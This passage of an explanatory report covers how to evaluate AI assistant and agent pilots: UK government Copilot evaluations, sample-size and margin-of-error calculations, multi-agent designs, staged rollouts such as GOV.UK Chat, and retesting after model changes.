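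Other differences are harder to explain. Using Copilot for scheduling saved 19 minutes a day in the pensions department and 9 minutes in the Government Digital Service survey, but lost more than half an hour per use in the trade department. Even before the adjustment, it saved no time in the trade department, so the adjustment explains only part of the gap. The trade department's figure is based on 14 reports and could be due to chance, though its users were also unusually dissatisfied with Copilot for scheduling. Meeting summaries were the trade department's most common use and saved 0.7 hours each, but in the pensions department they saved the least time of the eight tasks. Perhaps staff without Copilot seldom write up their meetings, which would leave little time to save, but neither evaluation tests this.

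The savings on email look more solid. Dillon and colleagues used Microsoft's records of Outlook activity instead of asking people how they spent their time. Workers offered Copilot spent 1.3 hours a week less on email than the comparison group, and those who used it regularly because of the offer spent 3.6 hours less. The pensions department's saving of 25 minutes a day is about 2.1 hours a week, which falls between the two. Dillon and colleagues found no change in the time people spent in meetings, though their data didn't show whether people spent less time writing up those meetings.

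### Which rollout each evaluation could support

The Government Digital Service has good evidence that civil servants will use Copilot and would like to keep it. About 80% used it every month, and 82% of respondents didn't want to go back to working without it. That could justify extending the trial, or letting interested staff keep their licences while somebody measures the benefit properly. The case for buying everyone a licence is much weaker, because the average saving per licence could be from 9 to 26 minutes even if every respondent guessed their time savings correctly.

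Large rollouts have followed anyway. HM Revenue and Customs, one of the 12 organisations in the trial, began giving Copilot to its staff afterwards, and Computer Weekly reports that they must first complete a 90-minute training session. During the trial, each organisation decided how to support its users, so the rollout differs from what the survey measured, probably for the better. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a separate 30,000-person trial that reported 43 minutes saved a day, according to Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*.

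The Department for Work and Pensions could use its results to justify renewing licences for the central office staff who had them, or offering more to colleagues who are equally keen. The results don't support a rollout to Jobcentres. In April 2025, the department gave all its staff the free version of Copilot, which can't search the department's own data. The department notes that its evaluation doesn't cover that version.

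The trade department's results are the most useful for deciding who should get a limited number of licences. They suggest giving licences to people who draft reports and summarise research or meetings, and giving nobody a licence for making slides or scheduling meetings. In interviews, staff in human resources and communications found Copilot more useful than staff in legal and policy jobs did. The evaluation doesn't show whether a licence is worth its price. Thomas and Woolgar (2025), in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, say that the department was still assessing value for money a month after the evaluation was published.

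None of the three evaluations supports a decision about agents. Microsoft added agents to Copilot partway through the trial, and the Government Digital Service left them out of its analysis, although many departments were eager to try them.

A lottery among the people who asked for a licence could have made all three evaluations more informative with the same number of licences. The losers would have been about as keen on AI as the winners, so the pensions department wouldn't have needed to adjust for interest. Dillon and colleagues' trial worked this way, with firms recruiting at least two workers for each licence in the draw. But a lottery has its own selection problem. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same trial, notes that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of it because those workers would have had only a 50% chance of getting Copilot.

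## How narrow the scope should be and how many cases it needs

Only 14 of the roughly 1,400 reports in the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot diaries concerned scheduling, too few to tell whether Copilot really wasted people's time on that task. A trial of scheduling alone could have answered that question with far fewer than 1,400 reports, but it would have shown nothing about meetings.

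Any pilot with a limited number of cases involves the same trade-off. In most pilots, the scope should be as broad as the rollout the firm has to decide on, be defined exactly, and include only as many task classes as the cases can support. If the retailer wants to decide about all its customer requests, it should sample from all of them. If it can check only 100 cases, it would do better to decide about one class for now, such as refunds, than to spread them over all its requests.

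### Narrow, broad and exact scopes

A narrow scope makes scoring easier. If the retailer pilots only refunds for undelivered parcels, it can write the success criterion on one page, and clerks will rarely disagree about it. Every case adds to the same estimate, so the estimate is precise. The managers also know exactly which requests the result covers.

A broad scope resembles the rollout more closely, and it can reveal uses that nobody planned. Customers might ask the agent what size boot to buy, or whether a coat will arrive in time for a funeral. In a pilot limited to refunds, those messages would go to staff, and the retailer would not find out how the agent handles them until after the rollout.

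Results from a broad pilot also stay useful for longer as models improve. Teams tend to limit narrow pilots to tasks that current models do well. If next year's model can settle billing disputes and the retailer piloted only refunds, it has no earlier dispute results to compare the model with. After a broad pilot, it has a set of old disputes with known correct outcomes and can test the new model on them within days.

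Narrowness is different from precision, though. "Simple refunds" is narrow but vague, because two clerks may disagree about whether a refund for half of a damaged set is simple. "A random one in ten of the English-language messages that private customers send by chat or email in March" covers most of the retailer's work, and anyone can check whether a message belongs. A firm whose results seem muddled should first try to define the scope more exactly, since it can do that without reducing coverage.

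### What 400 cases can show

Suppose the retailer checks 400 randomly chosen cases and finds that 364 of them, or 91%, ended correctly. Another random 400 would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of cases. The product p(1 − p) measures how much the cases vary, and is largest when half of them succeed and zero when they all do. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the typical error of the measured success rate. About 95% of random samples have a success rate within 1.96 typical errors of the true rate. For the retailer, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09/400), or 2.8 points, so the true rate is probably between 88.2% and 93.8%.

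Part of that range is below the 90% that the retailer requires. Under the rule that Chatrath and colleagues applied to the hospital audits, the lower limit of the range has to reach the target. With 400 cases, about 370 would have to end correctly. If the rate stayed at 91%, the retailer would need well over 2,000 cases to show that the agent meets the requirement.

The retailer's scope also requires 80% in each task class. If the retailer takes 100 cases from each of its four classes and 70% of the billing disputes end correctly, the margin for disputes is 9 points. The range is then 61% to 79%, just below the required 80%, so the retailer can tell that disputes fall short. If it divides the same 400 cases into twenty classes of 20, a class at 70% has a margin of 20 points. The true rate for that class could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, so the retailer can't tell whether it passes. Because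 n is under the square root, halving a margin takes four times as many cases.

Luck can make one small class look bad, just as it can make one office look good. If the true rate were 80% in all twenty classes, the lowest-scoring one would still score only about 62% on average.

For this retailer, sampling equal numbers from each class measures the overall success rate about as precisely as sampling in proportion to the workload, even though half the workload consists of order status questions and simple refunds. With the agent's unaided success rates of 95%, 70%, 80% and 40%, and each class weighted by its real share, the margin for the whole workload is 3.3 points with equal numbers and 3.4 with proportional ones. Easy requests fail so seldom that extra ones add little information. Equal numbers also reduce the margin for complaints from 15 points to 10.

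The formula becomes unreliable in small classes. If the agent gets 20 cases out of 20 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the agent could still fail on other cases. When Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. Their paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommends the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and from 48% to 85% for 14 out of 20.

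Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives similar advice for evaluations with fewer than 100 cases. He warns against the popular bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly redrawing cases from the sample, because they are often wrong at this size. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. That cutoff is partly for convenience, but it is sensible for a pilot report. For a class with eight cases, the retailer can describe what happened in each.

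### Rare but serious errors

A success rate says little about errors such as revealing one customer's data to another. Suppose the retailer wants 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing n cases without the error would be:

0.999ⁿ

This probability falls to 5% when n is about 3,000, so the retailer needs about 3,000 cases without such an error. After n cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error's rate is roughly 3/n. The retailer's 400 cases would therefore rule out only rates above 0.75%, or 1 in 133. If the error occurred once, the retailer would need about 4,700 cases in total to support the same claim.

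The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the retailer needs 6,000 clean cases.

Few firms can check that many by hand, but software could compare the names and order numbers in every reply with the customer's own account. The retailer may also know that a certain error can happen only in complaints, which are 10% of its workload. A rate of 1 in 1,000 requests then means 1 in 100 complaints, so 300 complaints handled without the error are enough. Making the error impossible is often cheapest. An agent that can open only the current customer's records can't reveal anyone else's.

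### Cases that come in groups

These formulas assume that each case is a separate random draw. But if a lorry breaks down, 20 customers may write about the same late delivery, and an agent that misreads the delay notice will probably get many of them wrong. Suppose all 400 cases come in groups of 20 like this. The number of independent cases that would carry the same information is:

n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

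Here m is the size of each group and ρ (rho) is the within-group correlation. If ρ is 0, cases from the same group are no more alike than any others. If ρ is 1, all the cases in a group succeed or fail together, and 400 cases give the retailer no more information than 20 would. With a correlation of only 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the 400 cases carry as much information as about 138 independent ones. The margin of error around the 91% success rate then grows from 2.8 to 4.8 percentage points.

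Checking more requests about the same 20 lorries hardly helps. Checking 40 requests per lorry would double the work but raise the equivalent number only to 163. Checking 10 requests about each of 40 lorries would raise it to 211 with no extra work.

Ignoring groups can do more damage than this. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites work in which the correct typical error was more than three times the one researchers usually report. An analyst can correct for groups, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction is also unreliable in small samples. It is better to draw cases from many days, customers and incidents, which avoids the problem.

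Running the agent five times on the same request shows how consistent it is but doesn't produce five cases. Chatrath and colleagues group repeated runs as one case when they calculate a margin, and they recommend grouping cases from one customer or site the same way.

### When to divide a task class

Since every division leaves fewer cases per class, the retailer should divide a class only if the combined figure could mislead it. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds on 90% of billing disputes over one invoice and 50% of those over several, or 70% overall when the two kinds are equally common. If the mix stays the same after the rollout, 70% is a correct forecast. If disputes over several invoices rise to 70% of the total, the true rate will be 62%. In general:

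error from combining = change in share × difference in success rate

Here the forecast error is 20% × 40 points, or 8 points. It is zero if the two kinds succeed equally often or if their shares don't change. The same formula gives the error in money if the average loss per case replaces the success rate. The retailer can correct the forecast only if it can count the cases of each kind. A pilot should therefore separate two kinds of case when they probably differ in success rate or in the cost of an agent's error, their shares may change at the rollout, and staff can tell them apart.

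| Possible division | Success or cost differs? | Shares may change? | Staff can tell? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes over one invoice or several | Yes, the agent has to compare invoices | Yes, a new billing system may split orders | Yes | Separate |
| Changes to a delivery address or to newsletter settings | A wrong address can lose a parcel | Yes, before Christmas | Yes | Separate |
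| Refunds for shoes or for coats | Probably not | Yes, with the season | Yes | Combine |
| Status questions from calm or irritated customers | Perhaps | Yes | No, clerks disagree | Combine |

The managers' decisions can also change the shares. They might leave disputes over several invoices to staff, which would reduce the agent's share of those to zero. They need separate figures to make that choice, even if customers keep sending the same mix.

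Dividing a class can widen the margin of error only slightly. If the retailer puts 100 disputes in one class, its forecast of 70% has a margin of 9 points and is 8 points too high for the new mix. If it puts 50 of each kind in separate classes, it can apply the new shares and forecast 62%, with a margin of 10 points.

Even so, 400 cases can support only five classes, because each class needs about 80 cases for a margin of 10 points at a success rate of 70%. If the rule suggests eight, the retailer should check more cases or combine the pairs for which the formula gives the smallest error.

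### Letting small classes borrow information

A hierarchical model offers a compromise between combining classes and treating them as unrelated. It assumes that the classes have something in common, and it pulls each class's result toward what the others suggest. The pull is strongest for classes with few cases. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, build on a standard version from survey statistics:

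estimate = γ × own result + (1 − γ) × prediction from all classes, with γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

The weight γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. It depends on σ², which measures how much the true rates vary around the prediction, and d, the square of the typical error in the class's own result.

Suppose the retailer has twenty classes, the prediction for each is the overall average of 82%, and the true rates typically differ from it by 8 points. In a class with 14 successes out of 20, the typical error is about 10 points, so γ is 0.38 and the estimate is 0.38 × 70% + 0.62 × 82%, or about 77%. The margin shrinks from 20 points to about 12. In a class with 140 successes out of 200, γ is 0.86 and the estimate is about 72%, close to the class's own 70%.

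That smaller margin is valid only if the model is correct. If complaints succeed 40% of the time and the retailer has only 20 of them, the same model would raise the estimate to 67%, because it does not account for complaints being harder. One remedy is to let classes borrow information only from similar classes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) lets small groups borrow only from others in the same domain. The different kinds of billing dispute could share information in this way without affecting the estimate for complaints.

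Another remedy is a better prediction method. Kawano and colleagues tested several on a benchmark with 34 types of question, sampling about 27 questions of each type. Simple averages had a typical error of 8.2 points, and pulling them toward the overall average barely helped. When the model also used data on how often earlier AI systems had answered each question correctly, and on which types belonged together, the error fell to 5.9 points. The retailer could similarly use the success rates of an earlier version of its agent.

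They also used 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated out of 100, and divided them into 63 groups. They estimated each group's average rating from a random tenth of the ratings. Their best model also used an AI judge's ratings of every response and facts such as the response's length. It cut the width of the 95% intervals from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of groups with the least precise averages. The data came from conversations rather than agents' work, but the researchers had all the ratings, so they could check their estimates against the true averages.

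Borrowing doesn't make up for a biased sample. When Kawano and colleagues made user-rejected responses twice as likely to enter the sample, the averages came out too low, and a larger sample didn't fix them. If a class's estimate passes the 80% mark only because it borrows from classes that did well, and mistakes in that class are expensive, the retailer should check more cases from it before the rollout.

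### How much of the work to give one agent

A pilot's scope is separate from the agent's design. A firm can pilot a broad range of cases with one agent or with several narrow ones that pass work to each other. Scope and design are easy to confuse because "narrow agent" can refer to either a narrow scope or a narrow design.

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested the second choice on value added tax for domestic and cross-border sales. Each case has five steps: classify the goods or services, decide which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the seller or the customer must account for the tax. Santos varied how many agents shared the steps and kept the tools, the model and the 40 synthetic cases the same. Each arrangement handled every case five times.

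| Arrangement | Correct | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 75.5% | 11,899 |
| One agent with a coordinating program | 72.0% | 11,317 |
| Two agents with the program | 83.0% | 14,590 |
| Three agents with the program | 83.0% | 13,591 |
| Five agents with the program | 77.0% | 15,845 |

The mistakes suggest why an intermediate number of agents did best. When one agent under the program did everything, its first mistake was choosing the wrong country in 23 of 56 failures. With five agents, 39 of 46 failures began at the last step, where one agent had to combine the records of the other four.

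The study is too small to establish this pattern. None of its four planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Two agents beat one by 11 points, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 21, and the range for their 6-point lead over five agents included zero. Two agents also used more text than one. When Santos let the single agent use a similar amount, it scored 76.5%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Each arrangement had 200 runs but only 40 different cases, so the margin of error on the 83% score is about 8 points, rather than the 5 that 200 independent cases would give. Santos estimates that a proper test would need about 90 cases.

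The results may not carry over to real invoices either. The same rule engine generated the cases and the correct answers, and Santos used a single low-cost model and one way of grouping the steps. He offers the result as a hypothesis about this type of tax work.

In another part of the study, he replaced one record in each case with a wrong one in the correct format. The success rate fell by 48.5 points with two or three agents, but by 31.5 points with one agent under the program. The later agents accepted the wrong record because it had passed the format checks. A firm that divides work among agents should include some wrong but correctly formatted records in its tests.

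Larger experiments don't show a general advantage for narrow agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations with the same tools and computing budgets. Groups of agents ranged from 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks.

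*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested that threshold in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. It compared one agent with a team of three: a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and a policy adviser. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business and tied in the other, and in the main analysis it trailed by 28 points on average. This is the closest test to the retailer's situation, but it probably exaggerates the disadvantage of teams in general, because the coordinator never saw the descriptions of the tools it was planning to use. Yang and Shi also point out that the relationship behind the 45% threshold is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for grouped data.

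Results also vary with the task. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran six multi-agent designs on 3,302 benchmark tasks, using the now-old GPT-4.1. One design beat the single agent by 3 points, and the other five did worse. On a separate set of research tasks, one of those five came first, scoring 46.7% to the single agent's 37.6%, but the researchers ran that comparison only once.

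Some evidence favours specialist systems. In *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026), a system built specifically to turn business process diagrams into working agents used over 95% fewer tokens than two general coding agents on ten workflows. But the researchers acknowledge that more tuning could have improved the general agents.

A division of work that helps today's model may also not help the next one. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair in which one agent planned and the other carried out the plan. The pair did modestly better with weaker models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the pair succeeded on 78.8% of tasks and the single agent on 78.7%, and the single agent cost less. The retailer could therefore start with one agent and divide the work only if doing so gives better results on the same held-out requests. It should repeat the comparison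 when it changes the model.

A pilot that divides the work among several agents still has to score whole requests. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with 11 specialised agents in six departments. Strong models often succeeded in more than 80% of their individual roles, but the best completed only 62% of the tasks. Many tasks failed because one agent didn't pass on a document or detail that the next one needed. If five agents in a row each do their part correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, only 59% of customers get the right result.

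## Widening the scope in stages

A firm can collect evidence through a staged deployment instead of a single pilot, giving the agent more work or more freedom each time the results justify it. Early stages cost little and their mistakes do little harm, and each stage tests something the firm previously had to assume.

### Five stages

The retailer can start by running the agent on 400 past requests, 100 from each task class, using copies of the records. Within days it learns whether the agent can handle each class, which it previously had to assume from the vendor's demonstrations. The copies must contain only the information that was in the records when each request arrived. If the record of a billing dispute already includes the clerk's refund, the agent can read the answer there instead of working it out.

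Old requests may not resemble this month's, though, and copied records never time out, as live systems can. The next stage is therefore to run the agent in shadow mode on live requests, which tests whether it can cope with the live systems and the current mix of requests. The Vietnamese bank's agent missed its two sanctions matches at this stage, before any decision depended on it.

In supervised action, the agent writes replies and prepares refunds, and a clerk must approve each one before it takes effect. The retailer can now observe whether payments go through, how customers respond and how long approval takes, so it no longer has to assume that a reply that looks right to a judge also resolves the customer's problem. But the clerks stop many of the mistakes, so the retailer can't tell from these results what would happen with less review.

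The retailer finds that out by giving the agent a small random share of live traffic, perhaps one request in fifty and later one in ten, under the oversight policy planned for the rollout. Clerks handle the other requests during the same weeks, so the retailer can fairly compare their results with the agent's. A small share limits the damage from errors, but it does not reveal problems that appear only at scale, such as a long queue at the central disputes team.

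Finally, the retailer adds task classes and offices and raises the share. Because offices differ in their records and habits, Cardiff should start with shadow runs even if Leeds has finished every stage. The retailer should also add only one task class or office at a time. If it adds complaints and the Cardiff office in the same week and the success rate falls, it won't know which addition caused the drop.

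### A rule for moving on

Before each stage, the retailer should write down how many cases it will use, what result is good enough and what it will do if the result falls short. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Cases | Move on if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 400 | The agent alone gets at least 75% right, weighted by the real mix | Tune the agent and test it on different old cases |
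| Shadow runs | 1,000 | The success rate is at most 5 points below the one on past cases | Find the cause and repeat |
| Supervised action | 500 | Clerks correct at least 90% of known errors added to their queue, at the pace of the rollout | Change the review policy |
| Small share of traffic | 1,000 | At least 916 end correctly, and at least 80% in each task class | Return to supervised action |
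| New class or office | 300 | At least 252 end correctly | Leave that work to staff |

The early requirements are low because they only decide whether the next stage is worth its cost. The full 90% applies before the rollout. The agent needs 916 correct cases out of 1,000 because one with a true success rate just below 90% would get 900 or more about half the time. It would reach 916 only about 5% of the time:

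0.90 + 1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 91.6%

The 1.645 is the usual multiplier for a one-sided 5% risk of error. For a new class or office, the same calculation with a requirement of 80% gives 252 out of 300.

After each stage, the retailer could write a one-page version of what Chatrath and colleagues call a deployment profile. It records the review policy, the reliability achieved, the amount of review, the cost, and the assumptions under which the result holds, so that the team running the next stage knows what it is relying on.

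### Looking at the results every week

The 5% risk applies to a single look at the results. Suppose managers check after every 200 requests instead and end the stage as soon as the agent reaches the required rate for that number of cases. An agent just below 90% now has five chances to get lucky. If every look used only new requests, the chance of at least one false pass would be:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

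The true figure is about 13%, because each look includes all the earlier requests, so its result tends to be similar to the previous one. With ten looks, the figure rises to about 17%.

A simple remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% among them. With five looks, each gets 1%, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.33, and the agent needs 923 correct cases out of 1,000 at the last look. Medical researchers use more efficient versions of this, called group sequential designs.

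The retailer can check for serious errors every day, because checks that can only stop a pilot don't make a false pass more likely. Retrying a failed stage does raise that risk, even with changed instructions and new requests, because the team gets another chance to pass by luck. If the team made five attempts and its changes achieved nothing, the chance of a false pass would return to the full 23%, so the team should log the number of attempts as well as the results.

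### GOV.UK Chat

The British government released GOV.UK Chat in stages and has published unusually detailed accounts of the process. GOV.UK Chat is an assistant, not an agent, and answers questions using guidance on the government's website. According to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the team began with five phases of about two weeks each and decided before each one what it wanted to learn. The first three phases were internal and included an exercise in which colleagues tried to make the system misbehave. About a dozen users tried it in the fourth phase, and the team invited 1,000 in the fifth.

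| Stage | People | Questions | Some published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not given | Nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the answers useful, but accuracy was too low for GOV.UK |
| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | Some users got no answer because of how they phrased their question |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | 73% of 45 survey respondents found Chat useful |
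| Unpublicised release in the app, from 26 March 2026 | Over 7,800 by mid-May | Over 15,000 by mid-May | Same level of performance as in the pilot |

The invited pilot also showed that some users dismissed the risk of wrong answers because they trusted the GOV.UK name, a problem that internal testing could easily have missed. The team went back to work on accuracy instead of releasing the tool.

According to the Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the website pilot placed links on selected business pages and had users join a waiting list. Tax experts helped to score the accuracy of answers while the team improved the system. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that the links appeared on 30 pages and that the pilot was limited to 15,000 users.

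The GOV.UK Chat team treated the move from the website to the app as a change of setting. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes several rounds of user research and a small test, partly because warnings about accuracy had to fit a phone screen. The service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists the methods of both pilots. For the website, these included scoring 1,084 pairs of questions and answers, running 99 usability tests and analysing 576 surveys. For the app, the team concentrated on what had changed since then, reviewing answers to 1,338 questions and having 144 people compare different answer speeds.

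Accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest figure, which the Government Digital Service published in March 2026. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance. However, Chat answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of all in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

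Some of the other results are weaker than they look. The 73% comes from only 45 survey responses, and its margin of error of about 13 points is too wide to show that users found Chat more useful than in 2023. Chat's safeguards blocked all 508 attempts to trick it into harmful or inappropriate answers, but that is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.6% for similar attempts.

The unpublicised release tested whether the results held for ordinary users. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that they did, but gives no accuracy figure. People in the app pilot had asked roughly four questions each in four weeks, while those who found Chat after the unpublicised release asked roughly two in seven weeks. The pilot's users had installed a test version of the app, so they were probably keener. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into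 GOV.UK app*, puts the app's registered users at 563,000 in May, so about 1.4% of them had tried Chat by the official launch. Having so few users limited the damage from errors, much as releasing Chat to a small share of traffic would have, but they weren't a random sample.

The team changed the model, the setting and the audience between stages. Chat ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2023, on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in the website pilot, and on Anthropic's Claude models by March 2026. The website version's answers are therefore weak evidence of how well the app version answers, even with 10,136 users. The posts about the pilots don't give a minimum accuracy for release, so readers can't tell whether 90% met a target or the team decided afterwards that it was enough.

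### Plans for GOV.UK agents

In August 2025, the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* set out a plan called "Scan, Pilot, Scale" for AI agents that act for people. The government had finished the scan, which included user research and early prototypes. AI companies would then help build a prototype over six to twelve months, starting with employment and skills. A national rollout could follow from late 2027 if the project passed an evaluation at every stage. Later agents might update an address on a driving licence or register someone with a new doctor.

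The government chose Anthropic to help build and pilot the employment assistant, which will give job seekers tailored advice and remember earlier conversations. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) says the organisation is also exploring simple transactions through Chat and handovers to departments' own support staff. Kowalczyk, in *Actions, skills and modes*, describes experiments with an agent that plans, acts and adapts its behaviour. As of July 2026, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026) said the team was still exploring agents.

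Chat pilots can help with this work, because the questions people asked show what they want done. But an accurate explanation of how to change an address isn't evidence that an agent will change the right person's address, so the team should start again with past cases or test records for each new action. If an assistant with memory misunderstands a job seeker's qualifications on Monday, it may give bad advice all week, so an evaluation should count that person as one case, not five.

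### Two companies

*Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes a staged rollout at the mining company Freeport-McMoRan. For six months, the company used agents to process about $500 million of invoices for one product line. It reports significant savings and plans to extend the agents to other lines. These invoices are a demanding test because the prices depend on the by-products in each load, but another product may have different by-products and pricing rules. The $500 million total doesn't show whether the agents can handle those differences, because it doesn't measure how many invoices they processed or how often they made errors.

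Salesforce, which sells agents and uses them internally, instead cut back from hundreds of agents to a few that it strongly believed would bring specific benefits. Andy White, one of its executives, told Lazzaro that the company had "chased too much all at once". Both accounts come from executives at companies that ranked highly in *Fortune*'s survey of AI use, so such rollouts probably go wrong more often than these accounts suggest.

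### When earlier results expire

The retailer's staged pilot would last seven or eight months. Each stage needs a few weeks of requests, and the success criterion adds a 60-day wait for disputed charges to both the supervised-action stage and the stage with a small share of traffic.

The model may not stay current for that long. In studies published in 2026, the newest model in METR's comparison of tests and maintainers was Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Lu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, and Chatrath and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. A retailer that started its pilot with Opus 4.6 could easily have had a newer model to consider before the pilot ended.

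A new model isn't the only thing that can make old results unreliable.

| Change | Results that may no longer hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent's success rate, and how well its confidence identifies errors | Rerun a fixed sample, then repeat the small share of traffic |
| New tool or instructions | The success rate, especially in the classes that use them | Rerun a fixed sample, and add shadow runs for a new tool |
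| Shift in the workload | The overall success rate | Reweight the results, and test any new kind of request |
| Less review per case | The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together | Add known errors to the review queue at the new pace |

A reduction in review is the easiest to miss, because nobody has changed the agent and its own success rate still holds.

### Pinning or retesting

The retailer can pin the model, which means it keeps using the exact version it tested. Its results then stay valid for longer, and it can finish the pilot without interruption. But it misses any improvements, and vendors usually withdraw old versions eventually. Pinning is therefore a good choice during a test, but afterwards it postpones the problem.

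The alternative is to retest a fixed sample of old requests after each change. This takes fewer cases than a new pilot, because both versions face the same requests and only those on which they differ matter. Suppose that out of 400 requests, 20 are right only with the new version and 12 only with the old one. The new version is ahead by 8/400, or 2 points. The margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(20 + 12)/400 = 2.8 points

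With a separate sample for each version, the margin would be about 5 points. The retailer can be fairly confident that the new version is at most about 1 point worse overall. It should still read the 12 new failures, because if most of them are complaints, a real loss on complaints would not show in the average. It should also run the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 25 requests, most of the 32 differences between the old and new versions may be chance.

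The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes this sort of retesting. The team checks changes against questions with known answers, and each round of changes has to improve at least one of six criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and reliability, without making any other worse. The rule needs some tolerance for small drops, because a change with no real effect would have about an even chance of looking slightly worse on each criterion. If the criteria vary independently, such a change would look worse on at least one of them about 63 times in 64. A firm could decide in advance to ignore drops of less than, say, 2 points, provided its sample is large enough to detect bigger ones.

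The criteria should also include speed. The Government Digital Service found that the latest models were more powerful but slower. Chat took 10.7 seconds per answer on average, and users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers.

A fixed sample also becomes less useful as a test over time. If the team reads its failures and rewrites the instructions after every update, the sample turns into development cases. Its requests go out of date too, so last year's parcels won't show how the agent handles a new returns policy. The retailer could replace a quarter of the sample every three months and run both the current and the proposed version on the new requests.

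### Releasing changes on automated checks alone

Once software can rerun and score the sample, a firm may be tempted to let a change go live without anyone looking at the results. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys on this by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they allowed certain changes on automated evaluations alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%, with 32% already allowing it and 24% preparing to. The share who expected to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

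Firms may have become more cautious that summer, but the surveys are weak evidence of it. VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members, and the August group had only 140 people. A larger share of that group had the final say on AI purchases, but this doesn't explain the fall, because the figure also dropped among people with that authority, from 88% to 61%. The groups probably differed in other ways, since reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, faster than companies could plausibly adopt new software.

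Another result from August is more directly relevant to whether automated checks are enough. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal testing and then caused a failure that affected customers in the past year. This figure doesn't measure how often tests give the wrong answer, because a company with one failure in 200 releases counts the same as a company whose only release failed.

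The retailer could reasonably release new wording for parcel updates after automated checks alone, because a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. Before a new model starts issuing refunds, a specialist should read the requests on which it and the old model disagree. The new model should then handle one request in fifty for a few weeks, while the old one handles the rest.
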